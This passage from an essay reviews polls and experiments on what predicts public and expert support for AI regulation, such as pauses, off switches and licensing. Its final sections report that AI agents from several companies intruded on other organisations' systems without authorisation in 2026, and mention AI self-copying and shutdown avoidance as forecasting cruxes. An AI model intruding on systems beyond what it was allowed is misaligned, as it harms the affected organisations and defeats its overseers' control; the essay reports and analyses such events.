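The ban would last until research proved that systems more powerful than today's were safe. Since 63% chose it over no regulation but only 21% chose it over standards, at least 42% of voters supported the ban in the first comparison but not the second. The predictors of support for a ban could therefore be very different depending on the alternative offered.

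When asked simply to support or oppose a proposal, 71% of voters supported mandatory safety testing before release and 59% supported federal testing for national security. Statements about human control had more support, with 86% agreeing that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 82% agreeing that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

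But the last two results probably overstate support for any actual law. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and the statement about the off switch didn't mention a cost or how the switch would work. A voter could agree with it but still oppose controls on chips or access to data centres, which are two ways researchers have proposed to make a shutdown possible.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans also depends on the policy. In the CBS News poll, Democrats were 27 percentage points more likely than Republicans to want companies to slow down or stop. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support mandatory testing before release (72%), while Republicans were more likely to support testing for national security (65%, compared with 56% of Democrats). Support for government-led standards was six points higher among Democrats.

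Republicans may object to a slowdown because they worry about rivals, as Ana does in the example. In the AP-NORC poll, they were more likely than Democrats to say competition with China was highly important. They may also be following President Trump, who has rejected calls for a slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Both explanations could be true even if Republicans and Democrats think AI is equally dangerous.

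### Why popular measures are hard to explain

Near-universal agreement limits how strongly any belief can correlate with support, as in the earlier example where 95% agreed. If we count everyone who was unsure about the off switch as not agreeing, a belief held by half of voters could correlate with agreement at 0.40 at most. The maximum is 0.90 for wanting companies to slow down or stop, which 55% chose in the CBS News poll.

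If we assume equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and leave out everyone else, the estimated correlation with party is about 0.07 for the off switch and 0.27 for slowing or stopping. Dividing each figure by the largest correlation possible given the level of agreement gives 0.18 and 0.30, so near-universal agreement on the off switch explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. Party seems to matter more for opinions about slowing or stopping AI than for opinions about an off switch.

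Researchers can find more disagreement by asking about a stronger measure, or by having people choose between two things they value, such as safety and innovation. In *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, 62.2% of Germans and 63.5% of Spaniards supported "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. More than a third in each country didn't, which is enough for a relationship between a belief and support to be visible.

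### Perceived risk compared with other predictors

The largest comparison of predictors comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. They then predicted the answers from several of the respondents' characteristics at once.

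People who saw AI as a high risk scored about 0.63 points higher on support than those who saw it as a low risk. People who knew a lot about AI scored about 0.26 points higher than those who knew little. Support also rose with age, education and income. Political ideology, occupation, trust in government and trust in technology firms were not significantly related to support.

Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals. People chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. Whether control was governmental or private, and whether rules were international or national, each made about a quarter as much difference. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology again made no difference. These choices are better evidence than answers to the general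 question, because people had to give something up.

A "high risk" answer in this survey could reflect worry about surveillance or unemployment, so it isn't an estimate of the probability of extinction. Perceived risk and support for regulation may also both reflect a general dislike of AI, so the 0.63 points don't necessarily measure the effect of changing someone's mind about the danger.

The findings on trust conflict with those of a 2023 US survey by Bullock and colleagues, which found a strong relationship between perceived risk and support for slowdowns and bans. In that survey, people who trusted the government more supported these measures more, and people who trusted AI companies or AI itself supported them less. The conflict could come from differences in the questions. Trust may matter little when people are asked whether AI needs any regulation, but more when they are asked about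 a measure that would give officials power over companies. The conflict could also come from combining data from seven countries, if trust in government predicts support in some and opposition in others.

Combining data from different countries might also hide the effect of ideology, because Americans on the left may favour regulation more than those on the right, while the pattern may be weaker or reversed in other countries. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which views on AI often divided along left-right lines, especially when regulation or jobs were prominent.

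Age is an even less consistent predictor. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. But in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried than those aged 60 or over. The questions and samples differed, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general claim about age and worry.

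Occupation is also a crude measure of whether AI threatens someone's job. Managers whose work AI can do would fall in the same category as managers whose work it can't. So the finding that occupation doesn't predict support is weak evidence about whether exposure to automation does. Workers may also worry about other people's jobs, which would fit the wide support for protecting workers in the AP-NORC poll.

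### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An earlier survey of US officials shows how party can affect policy views without a matching difference in perceived risk. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

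| Agreed that the government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

After adjusting for age, education, gender and other factors, Republicans scored 0.73 points lower than Democrats on a five-point scale of support for regulation. Support in 2023 was 0.37 points higher than in 2022. The party difference was largest, at 1.72 points, for a universal basic income, which people already argued about before AI became an issue. It was 0.61 points for rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair.

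Republicans and Democrats mostly agreed about what AI would do. Where they differed, Republicans were slightly more pessimistic. They scored 0.36 points lower than Democrats when asked whether AI would improve physical health, and 0.32 points lower when asked about quality of life. If expected harm were the main reason for supporting regulation, we'd expect Republicans to be a little more supportive.

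Officials who supported regulation didn't expect significantly fewer benefits from AI than those who opposed it. Perceived risk may still have been relevant, because Hatz and colleagues' measures of benefits left out dangers such as surveillance and war, and someone can expect both large benefits and large dangers.

Officials' expectations about particular effects of AI stayed about the same between the two surveys, and so did support for particular policies. But the share of officials who thought AI's overall effect by 2100 would be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and support for regulation also rose. A general sense that AI was dangerous may have mattered more than any specific prediction. Different officials answered each time, though, so the surveys can't show whether the people who became more worried also became more supportive of regulation.

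### Whether risk probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of existential catastrophe. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they republished in 2026 because they thought these numbers had more influence on policy than ever.

They argue that there is no sound way to estimate such a probability. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Physicists can estimate the danger from large asteroids by observing thousands of smaller impacts and calculating the energy of a collision, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI might escape control. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. Among AI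 experts in FRI's 2022 tournament, a quarter put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less and a quarter put it at 12% or more.

A good forecasting record doesn't show that someone's estimates of rare dangers are accurate, because ordinary scoring barely penalises exaggerating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. The first reports it exactly, while the second never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would have the better log score. The second could put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high, and still have an excellent record.

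Fewer forecasts would be needed than in that calculation if both forecasters predicted the same events, because luck would affect their scores more equally. Roughly 100,000 would then be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could make about comparable dangers, so the objection holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because giving a high estimate can show commitment to the AI safety community. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose measures that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

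A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's also hard to know that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepted that policies should be worthwhile if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also be worthwhile if it is high. This is a strong reply to the essay's conclusion about restrictions, but it doesn't address the essay's case against the probabilities.

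*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* instead argues that if there is even a 1% chance that within a decade people will build technology that humanity might not survive, urgent research and precautions are justified. This argument doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the risk. But it doesn't specify which precautions to take, so it could support anything from more safety research to a halt.

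Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 1% chance of billions of deaths would have drastic implications, so they want evidence for the 1%. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is supposed to justify believing in God. They think the people proposing restrictions must justify them, while someone who sees AI companies as imposing a danger on everyone else may think the companies must first show that their systems are safe. Two people with the same risk estimate could therefore disagree about policy solely because they disagree about who has to prove their case.

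Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and they can't get that from a single probability. With an asteroid, the useful estimate is the chance of a collision if nobody tries to prevent it. An estimate that assumed a successful deflection would be close to zero and would make the deflection look unnecessary. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of catastrophe would therefore not show how much a policy would change the risk, which is where Ana and Ben differ.

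### Inaccurate estimates can still predict attitudes

These criticisms matter less when researchers use the probabilities to predict policy views. Someone who greatly overestimates the danger of flying may avoid planes as a result, and researchers could find that relationship in a survey without knowing the true accident rate. Narayanan and Kapoor say the estimates mainly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI". If so, the estimates might be a good measure of worry even though they are a poor guide to what AI will do.

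For estimates of risk to predict support for a policy, people have to use the numbers in similar ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the risk at 15% and described her view as techno-optimistic, though many people would call 15% alarming. If such differences are common, two people with the same estimate may want very different policies, and the correlation between estimates and policy support will understate how much worry matters.

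The correlation could also overstate how much the estimate affects support. If some people give a high estimate and support a pause to show which group they belong to, the estimate will predict their support without causing it. A convincing reason to lower the estimate might then do little to change their policy views.

FRI's measures of what would change people's minds depend on more precise probability estimates than a rank correlation, which only requires that people who worry more tend to give higher estimates. Value of information, for example, treats a change from 0.1% to 0.2% as meaningful, even though a sceptic may not be able to tell those two levels of risk apart.

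## Whether changing a belief changes policy support

People who see more risk in AI tend to support stricter policies, but their belief about risk may not cause that support. Someone who dislikes technology companies may both fear AI and want to restrict it because of that dislike. The strongest test is to change the belief and see whether support changes too.

In an experiment in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the features of proposals for governing AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The results show what people want from regulation. But the experiment didn't vary how dangerous people thought AI was, so the relationship it found between perceived risk and support for regulation is a correlation.

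An experiment may find no change in policy support because the belief does not affect support, or because the material did not change the belief. We cannot tell which without measuring how much the belief changed.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. About 180 people attended. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, after which the audience asked questions.

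The survey asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming companies proceed largely unimpeded. This assumption is useful because it keeps expected regulation out of the estimate. In FRI's debate, some people had lowered their estimates because they expected governments to act.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that was a move of one answer category, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The change depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

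| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The reversal among experts is based on only two people. If two people change their answers at random, both will move down a quarter of the time, so this is hardly evidence. The smaller effect among people who knew the subject well is more convincing, and it fits FRI's debate, where well-informed people barely converged. But the survey asked about familiarity only after the event, and an hour of new arguments could have made people realise how little they had known. That would produce some of the difference between the groups.

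The question closest to policy was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, a net change of about 11 people. Overall agreement started at 93%, so it had little room to rise. Someone can agree with that statement and still oppose both licensing and a pause. Kestin and Soares report that people who raised their risk estimates tended to become more confident in them, but they don't report whether those people also came to see the risk as a higher priority. That comparison would be better evidence of the link between risk beliefs and policy support than either average.

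Kestin and Soares don't describe a control group or a later follow-up. Some people may have felt they should give a higher number after listening to Soares, who co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to skip the second. The results show that an event like this can change what people report that evening, at least among those who chose to attend.

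### Articles and headlines about extinction

Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment, part of a master's dissertation at Oxford, that asked 1,200 Americans about particular policies. Three groups each read a different article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful and described efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. A fourth group, the control, read none of them.

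The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the US drug regulator approves medicines. The frightening article also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

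In this experiment, the same material raised both perceived risk and policy support. But average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, which raised perceived risk the least. The differences in support for regulation between the three articles weren't statistically significant, so this ranking could be due to chance. If it is real, perceived risk can't be the whole explanation. Johanna's analysis points to the belief that regulation would work, which was stronger among readers of the hopeful article. For the pause, by contrast, fear was associated with more support and hope with less.

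That explanation needs a separate test because the experiment randomly assigned articles, not beliefs about whether regulation works. People who already like regulation may rate it as more effective. The experiment also used only one article of each kind, as a reader pointed out, so something other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also urges caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

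*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on extinction messages. The three experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines and short introductions about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the rise was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

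Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more worried about these immediate harms than about extinction. A warning that made people care less about present harms could reduce support for ordinary regulation even as it increased support for a pause.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development in one experiment and about AI governance and policies in another. The article's main text reports results only for beliefs about risk, but the data are public, so researchers can compare the effects on beliefs and policy views in the same people.

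Estimates also rose in smaller tests of real news coverage. *AI X-risk in the News* compared people's answers before and after they read or watched items from outlets including Time, CNN and Fox News. The average estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 points, depending on the item. Field's reading experiment with AI experts found no clear change, but it was much too small to detect a modest effect.

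### Weak messages and real effects

Campaigners have started to avoid messages about extinction, even if these raise perceived risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. To find which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, they repeatedly showed participants four messages and asked them to choose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

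This kind of test only ranks messages against one another. A message can come last and still increase support for regulation compared with no message, as Johanna's articles did. People may also be wrong about what would make them act. In the focus groups Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw the danger to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

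Other experiments show that messages unrelated to extinction can change support for AI regulation. Bullock and colleagues cite one by Heinrich and Witko (2024), in which presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support among people who knew more about technology. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's environmental effects, which made them more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation. So when an experiment finds no effect on policy support, the reason can't be that people's views on AI policy never change.

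### Changing the arrival date

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on beliefs about AI timelines. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the control group received no date.

Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but had no effect on policy preferences.

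The experiment had about 610 people in each group, enough to usually detect a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. But according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read the forecasts expected automation only somewhat sooner, and only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible.

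The experiment shows that telling people AI will arrive soon does little to change their policy views. But few participants seem to have become convinced, so it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they believed it. Someone who became convinced that AI would take their job within two years might well want a basic income. The policies tested were also all about unemployment. An early date might matter more for support for measures against catastrophe, such as licensing or a slowdown, which the experiment did not include.

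### Describing AI as an agent

The experiments on AI goals don't have this problem, because they changed people's beliefs about the AI a lot. In the first experiment by Pauketat and colleagues, 254 people read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. One group read that Corion couldn't turn itself on or act independently. The other read that a cool breeze had prompted Corion to switch itself on, drop its calculations and read about the wind instead. On average, the first group rated Corion's autonomy at 12 out of 100, and the second rated it at 75.

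The second group also rated AI in general as about 0.5 points more harmful on a seven-point scale. Its support for bans on advanced AI was 0.24 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 points lower to 0.71 points higher.

That null result doesn't rule out a substantial effect of perceived risk on policy support. The experiment raised perceived harm by 0.28 standard deviations. If the relationship between perceived risk and support for bans in Bullock and colleagues' survey were entirely causal, support would have risen by about 0.17. The estimated increase was 0.12, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.37, which includes both zero and the predicted 0.17.

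The bans were also a poor match for the belief. One was a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and learning that an assistant can choose its own goals gives people no obvious reason to support such a ban. Another concerned AI sentience, although leaving it out didn't change the result. Asking about licensing autonomous systems or requiring an off switch would have been a better test.

In a second experiment with 256 people, describing Corion as sentient raised support for the bans by about 0.6 points, which was statistically significant. The difference between this effect and the effect of autonomy is well within sampling error, so the results don't show that sentience matters more to policy support than autonomy does.

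In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the wording, but not the facts, changes people's views. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike terms, such as saying that models "think", and the other described the same systems as mechanisms. The wording had little or no effect on whether people thought humans might lose control of AI, or on any other view measured. A separate packet warning of catastrophe did change views substantially, so the method could detect a change.

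Hou and colleagues analyzed responses from 815 people after excluding those who did poorly on a reading test. This removed 19% of the people who read the mechanical description of language models but only 3% of those who read the warning, which makes the groups slightly less comparable. The researchers didn't ask about policy support. Their results suggest that calling AI an agent matters less than giving people reasons to think it is one.

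### Beliefs about institutions

None of these experiments isolated the effect of believing that institutions will adapt. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* came closest. It asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a technology company in ten years' time and coming to believe that the company's most advanced model had subjective experience. One version of the story included safeguards, another said there were none, and a control version didn't mention them. Participants then said how much they supported the project.

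The version people read had a large effect on support, accounting for about 12% of the variance after allowing for the difference between researchers and the public. By comparison, Corion's autonomy accounted for less than 1% of the variance in support for bans. But supporting a company's project isn't the same as supporting a law. Some people might also have been thinking about safeguards for the AI itself, because the story said it could have experiences.

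Participants also learned from the story whether safeguards existed, whereas in reality people disagree about whether governments and companies will introduce them. An experiment could test this directly by giving some participants evidence that governments reacted quickly to earlier technologies and others evidence that they reacted slowly, then asking about licensing and a pause. Distrust can lead people either to want strict limits or to oppose them, so researchers would need to ask beforehand what kind of failure each participant expected. Otherwise, opposite changes could cancel out in the average.

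### What the incidents of 2026 can test

Real events can change beliefs far more than a short article can. Hendrix recounts how AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems over several months in 2026. If beliefs drive policy support, that support should have changed afterwards.

Differences in polling method can produce much of the rise in concern about AI's pace that might be credited to the incidents. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% of registered voters thought AI was moving too quickly, and an Economist/YouGov poll in early October found 71%. The 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error, but Fox asked about the "use" of AI, while the Economist asked whether AI itself was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC, which surveyed all adults in late September with a third wording, found 64%, seven points below the Economist result from about a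 week later. Measuring the change properly requires repeating a question in the same words to the same kind of sample.

The share who thought AI was moving too quickly was higher in the Economist poll than in the earlier Fox poll, by 18 points among Democrats, 14 among independents and 5 among Republicans. The Republican difference could be sampling error. People may have been following their party as well as reacting to the incidents, since a reaction to the incidents alone would not obviously depend on party. By the time of the Economist poll, Democrats were attacking President Trump's position on AI in the midterm campaign.

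Hendrix's comparison also can't separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the call on 12 September, and all four autumn polls began after that. A poll taken between the July incidents and 11 September could help separate the two effects if the same question had also been asked before July and again after the call. Even then, the two causes would not be entirely separate, since the incidents may have been part of the reason leaders spoke out.

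The incidents could also have changed all three beliefs. Someone might conclude that AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't choose, that they are more capable than expected, or that companies can't contain their own products. A rise in support for a slowdown would not show which belief caused it. Pollsters would have to measure each belief separately, preferably in the same people before and after the incidents.

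### Whether forecasters and sceptics changed their minds

The incidents alone don't satisfy the top crux in FRI's debate, which depends on what METR or a similar group concludes about dangerous abilities. Getting into an outside system may help an AI acquire resources, but it doesn't show that the AI can copy itself or avoid being shut down. Still, the agents actually did things nobody had authorised, which is a kind of evidence the crux leaves out.

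The debaters' published forecasts date from 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the July 2026 incidents changed their forecasts, and whether the changes matched what their conditional forecasts implied. The Forecasting Research Institute has a more recent baseline from its LEAP panel, which it surveyed in April and May 2026. Surveying the same panellists again could measure how each person's risk estimates changed. To show whether policy support changes with those estimates, the survey would need new questions about specific policies, asked before the next major incident.

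Reports of experts changing their minds are harder to interpret. Mother Jones wrote in November 2026 that some observers who had been sceptical of takeover warnings had "partially changed tune", but didn't name them or say which policies they now supported. METR had published its report on the pace of progress at Anthropic by then, so the incidents may not have been what changed their minds. The report didn't persuade one sceptic of the intelligence explosion, who thought it left out too much.

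The people Mother Jones names were already worried. They include Kokotajlo, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR. Cotra and Christiano are married, so the three may not have grown more alarmed independently. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the intelligence explosion earlier, but he had already recommended a negotiated slowdown in July, so that change can't explain why he first supported one.
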